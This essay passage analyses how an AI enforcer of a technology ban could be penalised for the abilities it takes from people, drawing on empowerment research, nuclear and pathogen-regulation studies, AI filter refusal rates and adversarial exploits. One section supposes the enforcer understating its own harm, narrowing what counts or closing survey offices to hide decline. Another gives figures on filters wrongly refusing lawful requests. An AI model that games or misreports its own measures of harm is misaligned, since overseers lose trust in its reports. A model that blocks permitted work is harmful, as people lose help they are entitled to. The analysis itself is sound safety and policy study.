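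*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) used this method to train an assistant for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' method. In two other kitchens the pair scored 72 and 8.4, compared with 59 and 6.0 for random assistance. The "human" cook was a program that imitated human players, and the paper reports no tests with real people.

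The method also requires observations of what people do, and it measures only the influence they have through their actual choices. It would therefore miss the closing of a field where nobody works now, whereas attainable utility covers what people could do if they tried.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) came closer to that by counting skills. Their system learns many skills, or ways of behaving, and practices them until an observer can tell from the outcome which one it used. If it can carry out eight skills from some situation and the observer can always tell them apart, its empowerment there is at least log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A second part of the system learns to reach situations where many skills are available. In Craftax-Classic, a survival and crafting game, the system made tools, fought off enemies and unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements without any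 reward for doing so. The best earlier method that explored without rewards unlocked about 5.5 after the same amount of training.

Skill counting gives a lower bound on people's power, because the system may fail to discover some skills. This is a serious weakness for a penalty, because the difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound on the loss. Suppose people have 10 bits of power before a restriction and 6 after it, and the estimator finds 6 bits each time. Both lower bounds are correct, but the estimated loss is zero instead of 4 bits.

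Someone also has to decide which parts of the world count. In one of Ji and colleagues' tests, a simulated ant shared an arena with a ball. When everything counted, including the angles of the ant's joints, the ant went to the middle and could ignore the ball. When only the ball's position counted, the ant went to the ball and learned to kick it around. In Craftax-Classic, the researchers counted only the agent's inventory, because otherwise control over its own hunger might have counted as power. They also warn that a high score doesn't guarantee meaningful control. In one version, the ant earned high scores for tiny movements.

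### How well the estimates work, and how far they are from a society

The best check on the accuracy of empowerment estimates comes from AI agents that act through text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates empowerment by combining contrastive learning with a language model that recognizes different descriptions of the same situation. The paper tests this method on text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods, where empowerment can also be calculated directly. The estimates and the true values had a rank correlation between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means that both rank the situations in the same order.

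That is a good result, but a penalty requires accurate sizes for the losses as well as the right order. If an estimator put every loss at half its true size, its rank correlation would still be 1, but at λ = 2 the enforcer would choose blanket suppression.

The estimates were less reliable in realistic settings. On simulated websites, they were closely related to agents' task performance in three of four areas, but not in online shopping. One model got a high estimate partly because 40 percent of its runs went to real websites outside the test. In a customer-service test, the smallest model got the highest estimate because it invented many kinds of invalid commands and received many kinds of error message. An estimator with this fault might count a ban's paperwork as a gain in human capability, because applications could be rejected for many different reasons.

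The method did give higher estimates when an agent gained access to something important. In a modified website where agents had to find a password, typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure shows that the estimates are rough. A similar tool could help people monitor an enforcer's growing power, which is easier to record than everyone else's.

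These methods all learned from situations that a computer could repeat. The Craftax-Classic agent practiced for a billion steps, and Song and colleagues collected hundreds of runs through each small game, but a society's history can't be rerun. Song and colleagues also point out that empowerment leaves out indirect influence over what others believe and decide, such as a scientist persuading a university to open a laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, narrowed the question to one kind of lost power, in individuals, because that kind was practical to study. It found users who appeared to follow AI-written scripts for personal decisions word for word. Signs of possible disempowerment also became more common over time in user feedback, but the researchers couldn't tell why.

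### What studies of real restrictions have captured

Economists and policy researchers measure losses in another way, by looking back at a restriction and estimating what would have happened without it. Germany's nuclear phase-out suits this method well because the lost product was electricity, for which hourly records exist.

Germany closed 10 of its 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained an algorithm on plant operations, demand, weather and fuel prices. It predicted how much each power plant would have produced in each hour with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. The researchers put the cost at $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Even the largest estimates of the benefits, from lower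 accident risk and less nuclear waste, were far smaller.

This loss appears only in comparison with a modelled world where the reactors kept running. A before-and-after comparison would have missed it, because between 2010 and 2017 Germany's generating capacity rose from 172 to 218 gigawatts, its wholesale electricity price fell by about 40 percent, and its net exports rose almost tenfold. Asking people would not have revealed it either, since more than 81 percent of residents supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey.

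Even with such good data, the estimate was uncertain. When Jarvis and colleagues published the study in 2022, they gave a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The low end is 62 percent below the high end. In the three-policy example, if the loss were understated by that much, a λ of 2 would fail but a λ of 10 would still work.

American rules on dangerous pathogens are closer to a technology ban. After the September 11 and anthrax attacks of 2001, two laws tightened control over "select agents", the pathogens and toxins most useful as weapons. Elizabeth Casman's group at Carnegie Mellon University compared research before and after the laws. The number of papers rose, but funding rose faster, so each dollar produced fewer papers. The article *Pathogen Security* gives the group's figures for two regulated organisms and, for comparison, an unregulated bacterium, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*.

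| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

The rules didn't apply to *Klebsiella*, so they can't have caused its fall. Dividing the falls for anthrax and Ebola by that one leaves factors of about 3.7 and 1.5. The rules may not explain all of the remaining fall either, because money for select-agent research grew suddenly, and a new program has to pay for buildings and training before it produces papers.

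The scientists' accounts suggest that the rules probably caused some of the loss. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some told Casman their work took twice as long because of the paperwork, and that research money went to guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said it took about a month in 1998 to get clearance for the highest-security laboratory. By the time of the study, new staff waited six to nine months to begin training in a less secure one. Her laboratory had also spent nine months trying to obtain a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier.

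These rules covered a short list of organisms and left the research legal, so they were much closer to targeted interdiction than to blanket suppression. In the three-policy example, targeted interdiction was assumed to lower the chance of achieving a permitted goal from 0.90 to 0.85. The anthrax figures suggest that the drop could be larger, at least for goals that depend on the regulated organisms.

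A restriction can also affect work that it doesn't cover. In early 2025 the US government released a list of undesirable words. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer found in *Science under Threat?* (2026) that economists then used these words much less in sensitive contexts if their universities relied heavily on the National Science Foundation, which funds research. They add that papers acknowledging the agency's money did not drive the drop, and that the government has no direct control over the content of working papers. A measure limited to forbidden activities would miss this kind of caution.

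Some bans appear to increase research. *The Scientific Return of Biodiversity Conservation* compared fish species affected by China's 2002 Yangtze River fishing ban with other species, before and after the ban. The number of funded research programs on the affected species rose by 21.5 percent, and publications per program rose by 97 percent. The effect was strongest for species that weren't extinct and among researchers who could get to the river, so the ban may have helped by giving them more fish to study. If an enforcer's penalty used publications to measure ability, this ban would count as a gain, even though it limited what fishers could do.

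### Inventions that never happened

These studies counted things like megawatt-hours and papers, but an invention that nobody makes can't be counted. The German estimate covers electricity and pollution and leaves out the reactor designs that engineers might have developed if the industry had kept growing. The select-agent study can show that a million dollars bought 14 fewer anthrax papers, but not whether any of the missing papers would have led to a new vaccine.

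Averages hide this loss because a few inventions provide much of the benefit. Suppose 1 project in 1,000 leads to a major treatment and a restriction stops 200 projects. There is an 82 percent chance that none of the 200 would have led to one, in which case even a perfect record of what was lost would contain no major treatment. The expected loss is still a fifth of a major treatment, but it can only be estimated by forecasting.

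Researchers can sometimes estimate lost inventions by comparison with a similar field or country where work continued. The select-agent study used *Klebsiella* for this comparison, and Rohner and colleagues used British universities and American ones that relied less on the agency. But a worldwide enforcer that shut down all of microbiology would leave no unregulated organism or country to compare against. Lost inventions therefore become harder to estimate as suppression gets broader, which is when the penalty most depends on the estimate.

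Measurement understates the loss most in the case of a research freeze. The freeze on five new goals caused a loss of 4.0 units, but a survey of what people can do today would show none. No value of λ can compensate for an understatement of 100 percent.

### AI filters and missing training data

AI companies already block some requests to keep dangerous knowledge from a few people, and they publish figures on how often this affects everyone else. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reported that the company's filters for weapons-related help raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. Nearly all ordinary requests are harmless, so these figures are close to rates of wrongful blocking.

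The extra refusal rates, 0.38 percent for the older filter and 0.05 percent for the newer one, are averages over all users. Suppose that 10,000 of every million requests come from people doing lawful microbiology, and that all the extra refusals fall on them. The older filter would then block 3,800 of those 10,000 requests, or 38 percent, and the newer one would block 500, or 5 percent. Real refusals are probably less concentrated than that. But an average over all users is still a poor measure of the effect on the group that a ban affects most, so a penalty would need separate figures for microbiologists.

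Another approach is to remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed biology text that could help someone make weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and observed no loss in unrelated abilities. This is encouraging evidence that narrow removal can leave most abilities intact. But the abilities most at risk are closely related ones, such as designing a vaccine against a banned virus, and a good score in history or mathematics doesn't show that a model still has them.

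People who lose a chatbot's help can still use a library or ask a colleague. Blanket suppression would remove those alternatives too, so figures from AI filters probably understate how much people would lose under an enforcer with the same error rate.

### When the enforcer estimates its own penalty

The teams that built these safeguards also measured their costs. Outsiders can repeat many of the tests, which limits how much the teams could understate those costs. An enforcer that estimated its own penalty would have a stronger motive to understate it, and possibly nobody could check the estimate. At λ = 10, honest estimates give targeted interdiction 87 points and blanket suppression 38. If the enforcer put the loss from blanket suppression at 1.0 instead of 6.0, blanket suppression would score 88 and rank above targeted interdiction.

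The enforcer could get this result without reporting a false number, by counting only food, housing and health as abilities, or by looking ahead one year when most research takes ten. It could also stop collecting information. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that an AI able to restrict its own observations might raise its score that way. For example, if an enforcer closed the office that surveys laboratories, it would have no record of their decline.

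Honest errors can have the same effect when the enforcer compares many plans. Suppose it considers 100 versions of blanket suppression, each with a true loss of 6.0, and its estimates have random, independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.0. Each estimate has about a 0.7 percent chance of falling below 1.1, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 51 percent. Because the enforcer picks the plan with the best score, it would tend to pick one whose harm it had badly underestimated. A more capable enforcer could consider more plans, which would make the underestimate worse unless its estimates also improved.

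### What independent measurement would need

The people measuring the loss should have their own data, staff and budget, and the enforcer should have no power over any of them. They would also have to test what people can do. One way is to choose research teams at random, pay them to attempt permitted goals, such as developing a test for a crop disease, and record how many succeed. This comes close to the definition of attainable utility, because the teams try to reach the goals. It would also cover fields that few people choose to work in.

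Such trials could detect blanket suppression with few teams. If 20 teams each had a 0.90 chance of success without enforcement, about 18 would succeed. Under blanket suppression, each would have a 0.30 chance, and about 6 would succeed. Targeted interdiction lowers the chance only to 0.85, and a trial would need about 680 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the 5 percent significance level. At λ = 10, the enforcer's choice doesn't depend on measuring such small differences, so a modest program of trials might be enough for goals that people can achieve within a few years.

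The results would come too late to be the only source for the penalty. Casman's group published its findings eight years after the second law, and the first version of the German study appeared nearly nine years after the first closures. An enforcer choosing a policy today needs a forecast of the loss, so the independent group would have to make forecasts too, then use trials to check and correct them. For new inventions, it would need to record its predictions before enforcement began and, where safe, keep some regions or fields under lighter rules for comparison.

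Missing information should count as a loss. If the enforcer closed a survey office or lost a laboratory's records, the penalty would be calculated as if the people concerned could no longer achieve their goals. This would remove the enforcer's incentive to stop collecting information. However, a laboratory could then withhold its own records to make enforcement look more harmful. People living under the ban could also falsify their results, so the measurers would have to watch at least some of the trials themselves.

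## How violators can exploit the penalty

Penalizing the enforcer for lost abilities gives violators leverage over it. A violator could threaten to destroy a vaccine factory, for example, because the enforcer would lose points if the factory were destroyed. Anyone could find other things to threaten by reading the list of protected goals. These threats would not deter an enforcer scored only on the ban, since carrying them out would not lower its score.

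Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe the general problem. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it for control. In the adversarial form, a regulator makes choices using a metric, and someone with different goals learns the metric and acts first. A simple model is

regulator's metric = regulator's goal + X

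other party's metric = other party's goal × X

X is the part of the regulator's metric that is unrelated to its goal. The other party looks for situations that serve its own goal and have a large X, because the regulator will favor them by mistake.

Suppose an enforcer never interrupts the 10% of laboratories where interruption would cause the most measured harm, such as those that serve hospitals. If violators were spread evenly across all laboratories, 10% of them would escape. But once they know the rule, nearly all of them have a reason to move to the exempt laboratories, which were no more suspicious than any others before the rule existed.

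*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes how the energy company Enron legally manipulated prices by timing its maintenance in electricity markets that set production and prices by a known formula. Manheim expects simple systems to be the easiest to manipulate, which would make a penalty with a short formula and a published weight especially vulnerable. He also warns that limiting how hard an AI optimizes, for example by letting it settle for a good enough plan, doesn't protect it from people who exploit it.

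### Entanglement

A violator can tie banned work to a protected goal, so that nobody can stop the work without damaging the goal. For example, a company that supplies a region's vaccines might also hide a banned project.

Suppose that in the three-policy example, targeted interdiction leaves people a 0.30 chance of achieving an entangled goal instead of 0.85, as low as under blanket suppression. Each entangled goal then adds 0.55 to the loss from targeted interdiction, so five of them raise it from 0.5 to 3.25.

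| Entangled goals | Loss from targeted interdiction | λ must be above | λ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.09 | 64 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.36 | 20 |
| 5 | 3.25 | 2.18 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 4.90 | 5.45 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 5.45 | no value works | no value works |

With five entangled goals and λ = 10, targeted interdiction scores 92 − 32.5 = 59.5 and doing nothing scores 60, so the enforcer does nothing. With λ = 2, targeted interdiction scores 85.5 and blanket suppression scores 86, so the enforcer suppresses everything. With only four entangled goals, the enforcer would still choose targeted interdiction in both cases.

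Only the first of these results helps the violator. Blanket suppression closes the banned project along with everyone else's work, so a violator who doesn't know λ takes a large risk by entangling goals, and innocent people share that risk. A λ of about 6 withstands the most entanglement and still works with eight entangled goals. Designers could aim for that value, but they would need to know the other numbers in the example fairly well. A hard limit on loss is easier to defeat if violators know it. With a limit of 3.0, five entangled goals stop the enforcer no matter how deadly the pathogen is.

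The penalty is accurate in this case because people really would lose their vaccines. An enforcer that ignored this loss would ignore the kind of harm the penalty is meant to prevent.

Iraq's Al Hakam plant is a partial historical parallel. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told United Nations inspectors that the plant made a protein supplement for chicken feed and a bacterium that kills crop insects. The products were real and professionally made, according to an article from the Middle East Policy Council. The inspectors took four more years to discover that Al Hakam was the center of Iraq's biological weapons program. The plant had begun mass-producing anthrax bacteria in 1989. Several sources told the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, that the insecticide work was a cover for keeping the equipment.

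The cover story delayed the plant's destruction but didn't prevent it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the site had design features an animal-feed plant didn't need. Iraq admitted the plant's purpose in July 1995. According to a United Nations press release (1996), a team from seven countries then supervised the demolition of every building but spared some furniture, air conditioners, chillers and other equipment with civilian uses. Other producers can make chicken feed and insecticide, so Al Hakam's civilian output gave little reason to spare the plant. It would have been much harder to justify destroying a plant that made a country's only supply of insulin.

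### Threats against protected goals

When the enforcer stops a project, any goals entangled with it suffer automatically. A violator who makes a threat, however, still has to carry it out, which gains them nothing once the project has been stopped. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). His best-known answer is that people can make a threat believable by giving up their freedom to back down.

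Suppose a violator threatens five goals, each of which would fall from 0.85 to 0.30, and carries out the threat with probability t. The expected loss from targeted interdiction is then 0.5 + 2.75t. At λ = 10, targeted interdiction beats doing nothing unless t is above about 98 percent. If the threat covers all ten goals, a probability of about 49 percent is enough to stop the enforcer. A violator with a small threat therefore has to make it almost certain, perhaps by arranging for the destruction to happen automatically, in which case the threat works exactly like entanglement.

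Threats also need less preparation than entanglement, because the violator doesn't have to be involved with the goods. For example, anyone able to burn a seed collection can threaten to do so.

Rewarding violators for releasing what they threaten would encourage more threats. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar failure, the "cobra effect", named after a story in which the British in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. If an enforcer, or a government acting for it, offered concessions to anyone who held a vaccine supply hostage, people would have a reason to gain control of vaccine supplies.

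### Splitting a project into harmless-looking steps

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling illustrated how a rule erodes gradually with the example of a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with their feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step seems worth a fight. A banned project may also consist of steps that are each lawful and useful, and the penalized AI loses points for blocking any of them.

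Suppose a project has eight steps, and 1 in 1,000 of the laboratories taking any one step will go on to break the ban. Stopping a laboratory at that step is worth 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 points on average. If stopping it causes a measured loss of 0.02, the penalty is 0.2 points at λ = 10, so the enforcer lets the laboratory continue. An enforcer that judges each step separately will allow all eight.

The calculation changes if the enforcer considers the steps together. Suppose half of the laboratories that have taken the first seven steps are violators. Blocking the eighth step is then worth 50 points, and the penalty is still only 0.2. The penalty doesn't prevent this kind of enforcement, but the enforcer has to keep and combine records of what everyone does, which means much more surveillance. A laboratory with unusually broad interests will also look guilty more often than one that always does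 the same thing.

A ban can also fail without any violator, through small steps that add up. Manheim gives the example of fishing fleets in separate regions that can each see only their own catch. When the total catch passes a threshold, the whole fish population collapses. Similarly, several laboratories could each publish a result that is harmless on its own, and together the results could make the banned technology easy to build. Judging intentions would not prevent this, because nobody intends it.

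### Falsified harm and the Iraqi surveys

Violators may find it easier to fake harm than to cause it. If they can convince the people who measure the loss that five goals have fallen to 0.30, the enforcer at λ = 10 stops enforcing the ban, just as it would if the goals had really fallen. Manheim distinguishes feeding a system false evidence from hiding true evidence. For example, people can manipulate an online rating system by posting fake reviews or by discouraging satisfied customers from posting real ones. Unlike honest estimation errors, these distortions all favor the violator.

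The best-documented case concerns the sanctions on Iraq. The United Nations imposed them after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and after the war it said it would lift them only if Iraq destroyed its weapons of mass destruction. Evidence that the sanctions were killing children was the strongest argument for ending them, so Saddam Hussein's government had a reason to exaggerate the deaths. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compares the surveys from this period with later ones.

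| Survey | Who carried it out | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| Baghdad, 1995 | field staff from the Iraqi government | about 245 after sanctions began |
| Center and south, 1999 | Unicef, with field staff from the Iraqi government | 142 in 1998 |
| Kurdish north, 1999 | Unicef, supervising directly | 68 in 1993 |
| All Iraq, 2004, 2006 and 2011 | international agencies, after Saddam Hussein's fall | about 40 in 1995–2000 |

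The 1999 survey of the center and south appeared to show that the death rate had nearly doubled between 1990 and 1991 and then kept rising. The later surveys found only a slight increase. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the government rigged the 1999 data, either during the interviews or when staff entered the answers into computers.

The 1999 survey had many of the usual safeguards, including a sample of 24,000 households in the center and south, interviewers who were trained doctors or recent medical graduates, and a review by an independent panel that found no problems. But researchers had already gone back to mothers from the 1995 survey and been unable to confirm many of the reported deaths. *The Iraq Sanctions Myth*, an article in Pacific Standard, criticizes Unicef for leaving the fieldwork to government workers again after this experience. An enforcer's measurers could make the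 same mistake if they relied on interviewers chosen by the people under investigation.

When λ is high, a smaller overstatement of the harm from enforcement is enough to stop it, whether violators falsified the figures or someone made an honest error. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites two rival estimates of the extra child deaths in Iraq, 380,000 to 480,000 for 1991–98 and no more than 68,000 for 1991–96. Per year, the first estimate is at least four times the second. In the three-policy example, overstating the loss from targeted interdiction by the same factor would stop enforcement at λ = 30 but not at λ = 10.

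The false figures failed to end the sanctions, which stayed in place until after the 2003 invasion. But people on both sides of the debate over the invasion kept using them. Opponents cited them as a warning about what it might do to children, and Tony Blair cited them in 2010 as evidence that removing Saddam Hussein had saved lives. People can therefore keep using a false measure of harm after the dispute that produced it is over, and for purposes its creators never intended.

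An enforcer should not assume that reports of harm are usually propaganda. Dyson and Cetorelli accept that the sanctions greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine. If the enforcer dismissed every complaint as a trick, it would stop counting real losses, and blanket suppression would look harmless.

A violator could also use false accusations to send the enforcer after innocent laboratories, whose real losses would then add to the penalty for enforcement. *BWC Article X* (2025), a study of cooperation under the Biological Weapons Convention, describes Russia's 2022 claim that American-supported public health laboratories in Ukraine were violating the convention. Ukraine and the United States called this disinformation. According to the study, such claims could make governments hesitant to join legitimate partnerships.

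### Ignoring hostages that violators create

Designers could commit the enforcer in advance to stopping banned projects even when violators have tied them to things people depend on. Violators who knew this would gain nothing by creating such ties. Schelling argued that a threat is more credible when the party making it can't back down. Here, the same kind of commitment would help the enforcer resist threats, because it couldn't give in.

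The commitment harms innocent people when a violator doesn't believe it or doesn't care. Suppose that without it, violators entangle nine goals and an enforcer with λ = 10 does nothing, for a score of 60. With the commitment, targeted interdiction scores 87 if violators leave the goals alone, but only 37.5 if they entangle nine anyway. The commitment is better on average as long as fewer than about 55 percent of violators entangle the goals anyway. With five entangled goals, that threshold is 98 percent. Even when the average is better, a patient can still lose a medicine. The averages also assume that violators respond to incentives, which Bostrom's would-be mass destroyers may not.

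The commitment should cover *whether* to stop a project, but not *how*. Suppose the enforcer could seize the whole vaccine company, or use 3 more points to remove only the banned work and keep the vaccine lines running. The more careful method leaves the five entangled goals at 0.75, compared with 0.30 if the enforcer seizes everything. If the enforcer ignores those goals entirely, it seizes everything, because that scores 87 and the careful method scores 84. If it counts them when choosing the method, the careful method scores higher, at 79 to 59.5.

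The law on human shields makes a similar distinction. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids armies to use civilians to shield military targets, and the presence of civilians doesn't make a target immune from attack. But even when the other side has illegally put civilians there, the attacker must still take precautions to protect them, and it may not attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage. So an army, unlike a fully committed enforcer, sometimes has to refrain from attacking a shielded target. Some legal scholars would give less weight to harm to involuntary shields, to discourage the practice. The objection is that people forced into danger have done nothing to lose their protection, and the same is true of patients who depend on a violator's factory.

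An enforcer would be tempted to abuse such a discount, since calling a loss a self-made hostage would remove it from the penalty. In *Human Shields* (2020), Neve Gordon and Nicola Perugini trace a similar abuse by governments, which have labeled civilians human shields when they simply lived near the fighting. The label shifts the blame for their deaths to the enemy.

A commitment also has to be public, or violators can't respond to it. The enforcer therefore can't hide how it treats entangled goals, even though secrecy would otherwise help. It could still keep the penalty weight λ secret, which would make it harder for violators to calculate how many goals to entangle, but citizens could no longer check whether the weight was reasonable. If people can switch the enforcer off, violators can threaten those people instead. Removing the off-switch would make the commitment firmer, but the loss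 of safety would outweigh this benefit by far.

### Charging the loss to the violator

Designers could also leave entangled losses out of the enforcer's penalty and make whoever created the dependence compensate the people who lost the goods. The enforcer would then lose no more points than for an ordinary interdiction. This would discourage a company with assets to lose, but it would do little to discourage someone who expects to die in the attack. Compensation also can't replace a medicine that nobody else makes.

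Measuring losses against a world where everyone obeys the ban, one of the baselines described earlier, partly prevents violators from using the penalty to protect banned projects. A clinic that a violator built only to protect a banned project would not exist in that world, so closing it would count as no loss. But if the violator took over a clinic that people already relied on, the clinic would exist in the baseline too, and its closure would count in full. Designers therefore need a separate rule only for goods that violators have taken over.

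The enforcer could blame violators for harm it caused itself. At λ = 2, blaming them for half of the harm from blanket suppression would be enough to make suppression its best choice. Someone outside the enforcer should therefore decide who caused a loss, ideally before the enforcer acts.

The American attack on the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan shows what can happen without such a check. On August 20, 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed the factory with cruise missiles. American officials said it was producing EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Their physical evidence was a soil sample that they said had contained EMPTA. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999), a news article, reported that the sample had supposedly been collected two months before the attack and that officials offered little other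 information about it.

Human Rights Watch (1998) asked President Clinton to support a United Nations inspection and release the information behind the choice of target. It later wrote that the US government rejected Sudan's call for an investigation and refused to let an independent laboratory test the soil. Sudan sent researcher Michael Barletta's study of the allegations to the United Nations Secretary-General, and the study is reproduced in the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (1998).

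On the other side, the New York Review of Books describes testimony by Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, as striking but partial corroboration that the group was involved in making chemical weapons in Khartoum. But chemical weapons work somewhere in the city is weaker evidence about this particular factory, and the dispute was hard to settle without an inspection.

The factory's owners sued for compensation and for defamation. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case (Griffith, Ginsburg and Kavanaugh, 2010). The main opinion held that the case raised a political question, which courts may not decide, so the owners never got a ruling on whether the accusation was true. If an enforcer could make such an accusation and then attribute the loss to the accused, the penalty would give it no reason to check its evidence.

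### Supplying the good from elsewhere

A good or service loses its value as a hostage if people can get it from another supplier. Suppose spare capacity at other suppliers would leave people with a 0.75 chance of achieving each of the five entangled goals. The loss from targeted interdiction then falls from 3.25 to 1.0. If providing the spare capacity lowers the score by 5 points, targeted interdiction scores 77 at λ = 10, compared with 60 for doing nothing.

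At λ = 2, however, it scores 85, still below blanket suppression's 86. The spare capacity would have to cost less than 4 points to change that. Governments could simply pay for it from a separate budget, so that the expense doesn't affect the enforcer's choice.

Spare capacity is the most humane of the defenses, because it protects people even if a violator carries out a threat. But it is expensive, since most of it would sit unused most of the time. Some goods also have no substitute. A second vaccine plant would add risk, because its staff would have many of the skills and tools a violator needs.

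### Acting before people depend on the project

At λ = 10, each entangled goal lowers the score of targeted interdiction by 5.5 points, so the enforcer does best to act early. But evidence takes time to collect. Suppose a violator entangles one more goal each year, while the enforcer's confidence that the project is illegal rises from 10 percent in the first year to 90 percent in the fifth. If the enforcer waits until the fifth year, five goals are entangled and it does nothing. If it acts in the first year against every project that looks equally suspicious, nine of every ten projects it stops are innocent.

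According to a United Nations report (2005), secrecy kept Iraq's Al Hakam plant from being identified as a weapons site before the 1991 war, so the coalition didn't bomb it. Acting early would have required a willingness to attack or close plants on much weaker evidence. That risks destroying legitimate plants, as the United States may have done when it bombed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998.

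A gentler approach would address the dependence without accusing anyone. For example, any company that becomes the only supplier of an important medicine could be required to arrange a second source. This would prevent the most dangerous kind of entanglement and treat honest companies the same as violators, but it would also mean more paperwork and higher costs for all of them. American experience with regulating dangerous pathogens suggests that such burdens can slow research considerably.

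### Treaty clauses against hampering peaceful work

Two arms-control treaties contain clauses with a purpose similar to the penalty's. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, requires members to avoid hampering their economic or technological development when they implement the treaty. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly the same wording. It also gives members a right to the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and information for peaceful purposes, and forbids them to use the treaty as grounds for measures it doesn't provide for.

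Countries that had never wanted biological weapons had little to gain from a ban alone. According to *BWC Article X*, the promise of cooperation in these clauses did give them an added reason to join the treaties.

But Article X doesn't define how much hampering is too much, and members have argued about this for decades. During negotiations in the 1990s over a protocol to strengthen the convention, some members called for an end to all restrictions on transfers between members. *BWC Article X* calls the dispute over export controls fiercely divisive and says it may have held up other issues. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela argue that sanctions and similar measures, especially American ones, violate the article by blocking medical and scientific imports. The accused governments reply that they don't restrict transfers for legitimate purposes.

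A country that secretly wants equipment for weapons can make the same complaint about a ban as a country that needs it for vaccines. In 1988, Iraq tried to buy large fermenters and spray dryers abroad for its weapons site at Al Hakam, but the purchases failed because the suppliers couldn't get export licenses, according to the United Nations report. Without those controls, Iraq would have had better equipment for making anthrax. It instead moved a line of fermenters to Al Hakam from a veterinary laboratory, so the weapons program also took equipment away from civilian work.

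The OPCW, which carries out the chemical weapons treaty, calls upholding the ban while promoting peaceful trade "a very delicate balancing-act". Members of the biological weapons treaty are still looking for that balance. Procedural deadlocks kept their working group from adopting a final substantive report in 2025, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that transfer controls were still deeply contested in August 2026, when the group had only five days of negotiation left.

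Neither clause quantifies the harm, so a complaint can delay negotiations but can't lift an export control by itself. Under a numerical penalty, a complaint that raised the measured loss far enough would automatically stop enforcement. The rule would be clear, but it would give violators a much stronger reason to complain.
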